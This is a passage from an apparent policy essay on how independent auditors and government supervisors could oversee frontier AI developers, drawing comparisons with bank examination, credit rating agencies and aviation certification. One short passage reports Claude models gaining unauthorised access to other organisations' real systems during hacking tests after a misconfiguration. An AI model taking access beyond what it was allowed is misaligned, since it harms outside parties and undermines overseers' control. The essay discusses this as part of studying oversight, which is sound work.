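The difference in legal authority is harder to fix by hiring. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter a bank, and obstructing their examination is a federal crime, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### What others have promised

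Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed Amodei's idea. In October the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that provides for independent verification organisations. The bill would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

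That autumn, before it had announced any embedded evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired over how they communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from talking with staff, so a law that copied bank supervision would have to protect those conversations as well as give evaluators access to the building.

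On September 29, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that developers of frontier models agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls would monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
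2. An internal team would check that these controls worked and that staff fixed any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acted.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own. The accord's structure is more like that of a listed company, in which internal and external auditors both report to a committee of the board. No government official has a role in any of the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards.

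It is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the lack of uniform rules leaves evaluators in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess.

California may be the first to require examiners inside AI companies. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, issued on September 18, led to the expert report published in November. Jefferson Public Radio reported that he had asked the experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. The licensed verifiers described in the report would do much of what an embedded evaluator does, but unlike METR at Anthropic,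 they would answer to a regulator. The report also recommends that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns of dangerous models.

### From a private warning to closure

US bank supervisors usually begin by raising a problem with the bank privately. An examiner who finds a weakness, such as a bank that does not know how fast its depositors could withdraw their money, writes it up as a "matter requiring attention", and the agency sends it to the bank with a deadline.

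If the problem is serious or the bank is slow to fix it, the agency can lower the bank's rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5. Ratings are secret as well, but a bad one can stop the bank from buying other banks and raise what it pays for deposit insurance. The agency can then ask the board to sign a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement, not enforceable in court, that lists what the bank will change.

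Formal orders come next, and they are generally public and legally binding. An agency can fine the bank, make it leave a line of business or limit its growth. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. The cap lasted more than seven years. Agencies can also remove executives and ban them from banking. As a last resort, the authority that chartered a bank can close it and hand it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which pays the insured depositors and sells the remaining assets.

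Examiners write findings, and more senior officials and lawyers decide whether to go further. But bank managers know what could follow from a finding, so they have reason to take even a private letter seriously.

METR's evaluators have a very different set of tools:

| | Bank supervisor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to the bank's records and staff | Wide access by agreement, with some exclusions |
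| A problem found | A private finding with a deadline | A warning, which the company may ignore |
| Publication | Findings and ratings stay secret; formal orders are generally public | METR may publish, subject to narrow redactions |
| Stopping an activity | Can order it | No power |
| Changing the managers | Can remove them | No power |
| Closing the business | The chartering authority can do it | No power |

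### Whether publishing is enough

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert, told CNBC that she did not know what the evaluators would be doing without the power to give orders, according to 凤凰网科技. If an AI company picks the evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, she said, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up today without the government's help. She suspected that AI companies mostly wanted someone to look inside and tell the public that all was well.

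Albert Ziegler, whose team at XBOW tests unreleased models, said that the team had no veto. It could document a risk that the developer had missed and so force the company to make an informed decision before release, but the company still made that decision. Miranda Bogen, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, likewise says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them up.

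The best reply to Hill is that evaluators have power because they can publish their findings, which bank examiners mostly cannot do. Like these evaluators, a financial auditor cannot order a company to do anything, yet companies work hard to avoid a bad opinion. An evaluator who has seen the internal records can tell customers, investors and legislators that a company broke its safety promises, which they could not learn from the company. Anthropic has agreed to give up its veto over METR's findings, a concession an ordinary compliance department would never get, so Hill's comparison is a little unfair to this arrangement.

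Publication would also help with Amodei's main purpose, which is to let companies slow down together. Suppose two developers agree to limit the share of their research that AI runs, and evaluators at one of them report that it has exceeded the limit. The other can then stop complying, and everyone will know why. A company that wants the agreement to last therefore has a reason to stay under the limit, even though the evaluators cannot order it to.

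But publication is a weak check when time is short. Suppose an evaluator finds on Monday that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons do not work, and the company plans to release the model on Thursday. The evaluator can warn the managers. If they release it anyway, the public will probably read about the fault afterwards, and for a few days the report may help anyone who wants to exploit it. An evaluator worried about this would withhold the details, but then the public could not assess the warning.

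Market pressure is also poorly suited to the worst risks. A company that buys a cheap, very capable model suffers hardly any of the harm if someone else uses the same model to make a weapon, so it may keep buying after a bad report. Governments supervise banks partly because depositors and shareholders do not bear all the losses from a bank failure, and that argument applies at least as strongly to AI. Hill therefore seems right about immediate danger to the public, though she underrates what evaluators can do about false claims and slow decline.

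Evaluators who lack the power to stop a release could report an urgent fault to an official who has it, and that official could halt the release while a court or agency considered the evidence. Bank examiners already rely on other people to turn their findings into orders.

### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

Hill concedes that supervisors with all these powers have failed to prevent major bank collapses, and that after a crisis critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. The best-documented recent case is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. That April, the Federal Reserve published a long review of its own mistakes, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision.

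The bank served technology start-ups. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, as investors put large sums into these companies, which deposited the money at the bank. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

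Examiners saw many of the problems. In November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about its liquidity, its ability to pay out cash at short notice, but continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. In May 2022 they reported that board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate. That August the Federal Reserve lowered the bank's management rating and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding. In November 2022 examiners criticised how the bank modelled the risk from interest rates, which had been rising since March. The bank's managers had changed the models' assumptions when the results showed too much of this risk.

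On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and requested about $100 billion more for March 10, when California's banking regulator closed the bank. Supervisors had still not delivered the memorandum and were still planning to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

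Barr's review blamed the bank's managers and board first. But it found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they found. They kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus when they should have acted. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before criticising one. The Federal Reserve had also loosened its rules for banks of this size after Congress changed the law in 2018, and the review found that this had made supervision weaker and slower.

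The government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, including the uninsured ones, to stop the panic from spreading. Signature Bank failed the same weekend, and First Republic followed in May. Barr recommended that supervisors act faster, for instance by making badly managed banks hold extra capital or cash before their finances deteriorated.

About 16 months passed between the liquidity findings and the collapse, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. A supervisor for AI companies would need to turn findings into orders much faster. It might set some triggers in advance, so that failing a test of a particular safeguard would automatically delay a release unless a senior official decided otherwise. Examiners would then have less opportunity to wait for more evidence, though the triggers would sometimes delay a safe model.

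The case also counts against relying on secret findings. Depositors and investors knew nothing of the 31 open problems until the bank had failed. Bank supervisors keep such findings confidential because publishing them could start a run, as it might well have here. AI companies do not have depositors who can withdraw all their money in a day, so there is less reason to keep findings about them secret, except for details that would help someone misuse a model. METR's right to publish might be worth keeping even if a government agency took over the job.

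Outsiders cannot count how many bank failures examiners have prevented, because a bank that fixes a problem after a private letter does not appear in the news. A Plebe's Site therefore goes too far when it takes the failures of 2023 as proof that examiners inside banks do not work. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank does show that access and legal authority are not enough if the people who hold them are reluctant to act.

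### A supervisor with fewer powers

Daniel Tarullo (2026), who oversaw bank regulation at the Federal Reserve after the 2008 crisis, noted that people who study bank supervision broadly agree that it failed in 2023 but not on a remedy. He added that the agencies have never set out even a moderately well-specified principle to guide supervision, which has few parallels elsewhere in government. Anyone who wants to copy bank supervision for AI would first have to work out what a supervisor may demand of a company that has broken no rule.

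Banks and their lawyers say that examiners already demand too much. Margaret Tahyar, a lawyer who advises banks, told Congress in April 2025 that examiners needed less accountability when their work was more quantitative. She argued that they now make highly discretionary judgments about a bank's governance, controls and managers, mostly in secret, and should have to answer for them (Tahyar, 2025). AI examiners would have even more discretion at first, because there are few agreed rules for AI safety.

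US regulators have since moved in Tahyar's direction. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed that examiners issue formal criticisms mainly for practices that could seriously harm a bank's finances, or for breaches of the law. That autumn, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. It also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

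Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, had already ordered another review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reported that it would focus on whether supervisors had properly captured the bank's actual risk exposures. This focus has some merit, since examiners produced many findings about governance but were slow to confront the danger in the bank's bond holdings. But the governance findings were correct, and they came months before the finding on interest-rate risk. If examiners had needed to wait for clear evidence of financial harm, they might have said less and said it later.

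The same choice would arise at an AI company. An examiner might find that managers routinely overrule the safety team, even though every model released so far has behaved well. If the rules allowed criticism only of serious and demonstrable harm, the examiner could not object until a model had caused such harm.

In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap the new limits on bank examiners. She warned that the limits could prevent supervisors from keeping up with the risks that AI creates for banks (Jon Hill, 2026, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

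## The case that finance is the wrong model

Warren and the regulators disagree about how hard examiners should press a bank, but both assume that banks need examiners. Some critics of the AI proposals make a more basic objection, that finance is the wrong industry to copy, or that policymakers are about to copy the part of finance that failed in 2008.

### The rating agencies

In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), Keller Scholl argues that licensed private verifiers of AI would behave like the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis. Scholl is an independent policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at RAND, a research institute.

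A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to grades that investors call junk. In the years before the crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices. The bottom slice took the first losses, and the top slice lost money only after all the slices below it were wiped out. Many investors wanted AAA securities, and regulations kept some of them from buying anything with a low rating, so a bank earned more from a pool if it could sell more of it as AAA.

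The bank chose the agency and paid it. Suppose a pool is worth $1 billion. One agency would rate the top $760 million AAA, because it wants $240 million underneath to absorb losses. A second agency has a more optimistic model and would rate $800 million AAA. The bank hires the second agency and sells another $40 million at the best price, while the first agency earns little or nothing. After losing a few deals like this, the first agency's managers have a strong reason to become more optimistic too, so ratings can get worse without anyone lying.

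A US Senate subcommittee investigated the credit rating agencies after the crash. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), attributes the inaccurate ratings to the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, poor models and too few staff, as well as the conflict of interest in how the agencies were paid.

From 2000 to 2007, the rating agency Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. Only six private companies in the United States had that rating. Of the AAA securities from 2006 and 2007 backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), rating agencies later cut more than 90 percent to junk. The eventual losses were much smaller than the downgrades suggest. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig calculated that AAA mortgage securities without government backing had lost 2.3 percent on average by the end of 2013.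 But the fall in the securities' market price was enough to ruin firms that had borrowed heavily to buy them.

The rating agencies were slow to act on what they knew. According to Alexander and Ahmad's *Ratings under fire*, all three leading agencies had warned about recent subprime loans by late 2006, but many of the downgrades came only from July 2007, after several large hedge funds had collapsed. Standard & Poor's did not agree to a penalty until 2015, when it settled for about $1.4 billion, and Moody's agreed to pay about $860 million in 2017. Both are still in business. Scholl points out that an agency that turned down bad deals would have lost customers immediately, while one that accepted them risked an affordable fine many years later.

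Scholl finds the same weakness in auditing. The accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its clients and collapsed, but governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left.

AI developers would likewise choose and pay their verifiers, so Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price. Customers might not object, since much of the risk from AI falls on others. Some may prefer a developer that spends less on safety and more on features, whereas people who buy a building want strict fire rules because they could lose it.

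One proposed remedy for the rating agencies was to stop banks from choosing them. James Lardner, writing for the think tank Demos, proposed an independent office, funded by a fee on securities transactions, that would assign agencies at random. The SEC made milder changes in 2008 and 2009, such as barring the staff who decide ratings from negotiating fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. Scholl doubts that random assignment would suit AI, because it would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their tests. A government could keep some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers whose earlier findings had held up, if it could measure this well.

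Scholl was replying to Andrew Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers. He argued that competition would force the science of measuring AI safety to keep up with AI, and that a verifier that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. He conceded that accreditation can become a rubber stamp. His only answer was that people already know how to work on that problem.

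Fathom has since given a fuller answer, though not one addressed to Scholl. In July 2026 it welcomed the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) because the Act would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Officials would have to revoke the licence if models that the verifier had approved turned out not to control catastrophic risk adequately, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not carried out. Verifiers would also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide unfavourable findings.

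This deals with part of Scholl's objection. A verifier that lost its licence would go out of business, whereas the rating agencies survived their fines, so a verifier would protect itself by reporting problems. But each developer would still hire its own verifier, and someone in government would have to notice that an approval was wrong. There may also be only a few licensed verifiers, and officials could then be as reluctant to close one as they are to close a large accounting firm. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to act early, before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

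### Losses that nobody can repay

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024. The US economy can withstand flawed audits partly because it has protections besides auditors and examiners. A bank's capital absorbs losses first, and federal insurance covers smaller deposits if the capital runs out. As the "lender of last resort", the Federal Reserve can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. A separate fund repays customers of failed brokers, up to a limit, if their money or shares are missing. After the failures of 2023, the FDIC charged other banks, mostly large ones, about $16 billion to cover the cost of protecting uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

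All these protections work by replacing lost money. If an AI model helped someone spread a lethal virus, no fund could bring the victims back. If a thief copied a dangerous model, its developer could not recover every copy. An error rate that investors can tolerate might therefore be far too high for the worst AI risks.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 20 frontier models a year and each has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that leads to an irreversible disaster. With no checks, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 percent. An auditor who caught nine out of ten of these flaws would reduce it to 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18 percent, which is far lower but still intolerable.

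AI has a few partial substitutes for the financial protections, such as withdrawing a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch, citing national security. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government had flagged was dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The FRONTIER Act would create a formal procedure for such cases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or 90 days on a full finding, with a right of appeal to the courts. But withdrawal works only while a model runs on computers the developer controls, because the government cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

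Another substitute is to give defenders a head start. Under a White House framework that Techdirt described, citing Axios, developers may submit a model to the government up to 30 days before its release. The government tests the model's hacking abilities and shares it with federal agencies and trusted companies, which can then look for weaknesses in their own software. This would help most with cyberattacks. It would help less with biological attacks, because 30 days is not long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

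Insurance is a third possibility. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) hope that independent verification will allow a market in insurance against frontier AI risk. Such a market is hard to create now because insurers have no trusted outside source on the size of the risk. An insurer could pay many of the victims of a moderate disaster and would charge careless developers more. But it could not cover losses larger than its own funds or undo a disaster of any size.

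The objection that the harm cannot be reversed does not apply to most AI failures. Money can largely repair the damage when a model gives bad tax advice or helps a fraudster, and the same is true of many cyberattacks. Some losses in finance are also irreversible. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 crisis, and rescuing the banks did not give these back. The lack of a financial backstop is a good reason to add stricter checks for a few extreme risks, but it does not justify doing without audits.

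It also makes the standard for those checks more important. The FRONTIER Act would treat the control of catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed the risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Regulators routinely make such comparisons for risks with a long record of accidents. For an engineered pandemic, they would have to guess the probability, and a small change in the guess could reverse the result.

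### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems to find out when governments do the audits themselves and when they leave them to private firms. Eight were American, and the ninth was the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

They scored each industry on up to seven factors: how uncertain its risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how much public attention it gets, how concentrated the market is, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the information is, and how rare the necessary skills are. They rated each factor 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) and averaged the ratings.

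| What the auditors check | Average score |
|---|---|
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.5 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Large online platforms | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 |
| Civil aircraft | 2.43 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 |

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were more severe and uncertain, the information more sensitive and the claims harder to verify. In aviation, officials help write the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. Private firms do most of this work for company accounts, where there are thousands of companies to check and a mistake does less harm to outsiders.

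Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work on AI in a similar way. Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, would run the most critical tests, such as those that look inside a model for an ability to help with biological weapons. An auditor chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and the results of these tests could be dangerous if misused. There are few enough frontier developers that a public body could manage the critical tests. Private auditors, under public oversight, could examine a company's management and much of its security, and run standard tests that need no secret information.

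The scores are rough. Stein and colleagues measured public attention by counting Google News results, and rated the potential harm from bad accounting as low because Britain's register of national risks did not list it. They also describe how these systems divide the work without assessing how well each one performs. The scores for AI range from a point between credit ratings and power grids to one above nuclear plants, so someone who thinks that AI risks are modest could use the same table to argue for private auditors.

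They think a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of people to do this work for AI. They counted about 1,800 doing it at the US aviation regulator and 1,200 working on medical devices at the Food and Drug Administration. They counted only two overseeing company auditors, but that figure covers the SEC and not the PCAOB, which has hundreds of employees. Relying on private auditors therefore saves the government fewer staff than their comparison implies.

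The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It was discussing a plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not have blocked a release under that plan, and a developer could have released its model if the evaluation was late, so a staff shortage would have made the requirement nearly worthless.

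In June 2026, three months before he cited the banking precedent, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took aviation as his main model. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets detailed safety standards. Amodei wants something similar for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Qualified outsiders would test each one for four risks:

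- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government's power to block or reverse a release would cover only these four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei would accept either a government agency or authorised private organisations as the tester. The main thing AI regulation would gain by copying aviation is the power to stop a release, since an aircraft without a certificate may not carry passengers, whereas a company with a bad audit opinion can keep selling its products. Amodei added that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need tougher rules.

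Aviation regulators have also relied on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings set off flight-control software that Boeing had not fully explained to regulators. The power to withhold approval is useful only if regulators understand what they are approving.

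Certifying a new airliner also takes years, and its design then changes slowly, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) rejects nuclear power as a source of methods for this reason and prefers finance, where a firm can lose millions in seconds. It also draws on cybersecurity for dealing with attackers and on environmental regulation for harm to outsiders. Borrowing from several industries seems better than looking for one that matches AI in every respect. The point about speed also partly defends finance, which may be a good guide to checking a company that changes from week to week even if it is a poor guide to approving a release.

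Defenders of private verifiers also question how independent a government agency would be. After the 2008 crisis, some Europeans proposed a public rating agency, and critics replied that governments also borrow money and would be rating themselves. GlobalCapital's *Credit Rating Agencies* adds that a public agency might struggle to hire and keep people who can understand complex new products. Because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will, Freedman would have private verifiers measure the risks and leave only the decisions to officials. Scholl replies that facts are not so easily separated from politics, since good evidence on vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of political fights.

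In the Fable 5 dispute, the government showed almost none of its evidence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. An agency that can stop a release should have to give its reasons to someone outside the government who can check them, such as a judge with expert advisers. Stein and colleagues' division of work would allow this, because private and public testers would both know the models.

### Who gains from audit rules

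Rules can also favour the largest companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and critics on the left and the right suspect AI companies of trying to do the same.

One argument against the finance model is that the fixed costs of audits weigh most on small companies. A $1 million audit costs a company with $10 million in annual revenue a tenth of that revenue, but costs a company with $50 billion only 0.002 percent. After the Enron scandal, Congress required public companies to have auditors check their financial controls. The US Government Accountability Office found that, among companies that had complied, the smallest paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for the largest. Congress later exempted the smallest companies from the requirement.

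The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have tried to avoid this. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says that tying the duties to heavy AI spending leaves smaller companies free to build new technology. Only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit. For a developer spending $1 billion over that period, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.3 percent of its annual AI spending. Licensed verifiers would assess only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years.

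Thresholds like these largely resolve the complaint about cost, but if it becomes cheaper to train a dangerous model, a small company may build one without needing an audit. The bill would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to require audits of such companies.

Exempting small companies does not settle who writes the rules. Dave Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require its competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that commercial ambition comes first. Like Hill, he doubts that evaluators can do much without government enforcement, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. From the right, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI,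 accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stirring up fear to capture its regulators.

There is some evidence that the largest companies have an insider advantage. According to Techdirt, the White House explained its testing framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies but did not plan to publish it. The companies that signed the September accord will also meet regularly to set standards. A start-up left out of these discussions may have to guess what the tests will require.

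However, a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good one. If Anthropic adopted a precaution because it works, making competitors adopt it too would reduce risk. The suspicion is more useful as a reason to change how governments write the standards. They could, for instance, publish drafts, invite smaller companies and outside researchers to comment, and ask for evidence that each requirement catches real problems.

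Critics on the left and right favor different remedies. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Many on the right would rather rely on competition, and on courts after something has gone wrong, because they doubt regulators know enough to write good rules in advance. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack this knowledge, and said this was one reason he had earlier asked only for transparency. Others on the right support verification if it is flexible. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, backs the FRONTIER Act because it would license verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law.

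Liability has advantages over audits. A careful start-up would pay nothing unless it caused harm, and the government would not have to decide in advance which tests matter. Each company would look for the cheapest way to make its own products safer. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents it would never have published.

The main weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $200 million a year on a precaution that removed the danger, even though doing so would save everyone else far more. A lawsuit also comes too late for anyone who has died, and victims may be unable to prove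 which model contributed to an attack.

A government could make developers buy insurance against damage they could not pay for themselves. An insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect a developer before setting a premium, and would need qualified people to do it. Relying on liability for the largest risks would therefore probably create work for AI auditors even if no law required an audit. Because the insurer would pay for the auditors' mistakes, it would have a reason to hire strict ones.

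## Whether an auditor must know as much as the developer

An insurer that wanted a strict AI auditor would have to decide how much the auditor needs to know. If auditors must know as much as the developers' own staff, there may never be enough of them. If they can do the job knowing less, accountants, lawyers and engineers from other industries could do much of the work.

The expertise gap is the difference in knowledge between auditors and the people whose work they examine. Financial auditors work despite a large gap. For example, nobody expects the accountants who audit an oil company to study geology first, even though they could not themselves estimate how much oil lies under a field, and that estimate affects the company's profit.

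### Why auditors might manage with less

Nobody appears to have published the full case for AI auditors who know less than the developer, so any complete version must be reconstructed from auditing rules and recent practice. The case starts from the fact that a developer seeking a clean opinion must show why it deserves one. An auditor who cannot follow the explanation can withhold the opinion.

AI evaluators already work partly this way. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" to answer. The answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). But the person giving an explanation usually wants the auditor to be satisfied, so under the PCAOB's rules a financial auditor cannot rely only on what company staff say, and also needs records or a test.

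Checking a piece of work also tends to take less time and skill than doing it. A team may need months to design a biology test for a model and grade the answers, while an auditor can check a random sample of the graded answers against the published scores in a few days. If 5 percent of the grades are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong grade (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>). But the auditor still has to recognise it. An auditor who recognises half of the wrong grades has a 78 percent chance of noticing at least one, and an auditor who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one will notice none, however large the sample.

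Another part of the argument is that many safety failures come from how a company is run. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wanted people to look beyond particular rules and laws to the companies' culture.

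An auditor needs only ordinary IT experience to check for some failures, such as a test computer that is connected to the internet when it shouldn't be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

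Judging what the incidents reveal about the models takes more knowledge than finding the open connection. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this explanation, as Mowshowitz recounts. A generalist could have found the connection but would have had little basis for questioning the letter.

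Auditors can also hire specialists who have the knowledge they lack. A financial auditor may ask an actuary to check an insurer's estimate of future claims, or a petroleum engineer to check an oil company's reserves. The PCAOB requires the auditor to assess the specialist's qualifications and objectivity, and to evaluate the work before relying on it. The auditor remains responsible for the audit opinion.

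Brundage and colleagues would organise AI audits in a similar way. A lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit and subcontract the parts that need rare skills, so a large professional services firm could work with a small group that tests models. But they want auditors to have at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further expertise for subjects such as biological weapons, and they do not think generalists could run the audit. Illinois's new law is less demanding and requires experience of working with experts in frontier model safety.

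### Not knowing what to ask

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies existential risk, has by his own account audited about 30 AI companies. He argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role that the auditors lack. He told Jacek Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none.

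Access to a company's staff is most useful to an auditor who knows what to ask them. Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 99 percent of the dangerous requests in a test. The auditor asks whether any of those requests were in the training data, because a model can learn to refuse particular requests without becoming safer in general. The staff reply that they searched for the requests and removed them. An auditor who has never prepared training data might accept this honest answer and wrongly conclude that the test result is reliable. One who has would ask how they searched, since a search for exact copies misses reworded or translated versions.

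Relying on the company to explain its work to the auditor has a serious weakness. Employees can answer only the questions the auditor asks, and they may share a blind spot that keeps them from mentioning a problem. Hiring a specialist solves this only if the lead auditor knows that one is needed.

Chiodo's rule concerns roles and not the number of people, so one person who understands training data could examine the work of fifty. Even so, taken literally, it would rule out most audits in other industries. Accountants can audit drug companies without a chemist for every laboratory because they give an opinion on the accounts and not on whether the drugs work. Likewise, how much an AI auditor must know depends on the question the auditor has to answer.

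### Three questions about one claim

Suppose a developer says in a risk report that its new model gives novices little help with growing a dangerous virus. Its evidence is a trial with 40 people who had no laboratory training. They attempted a harmless version of the task, 20 with the model's help and 20 with only a search engine. Five people succeeded with the model and three with the search engine. The developer reports no statistically significant difference.

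#### Did the company do what it said?

An auditor could check that the trial took place, that it included 40 people, that none of them had laboratory training, and that the company didn't leave anyone out of the results without disclosure. The auditor would also confirm that the company tested the model it later released. This takes experience with records and interviews and enough knowledge of computing to compare the tested model with the released one, but almost no biology.

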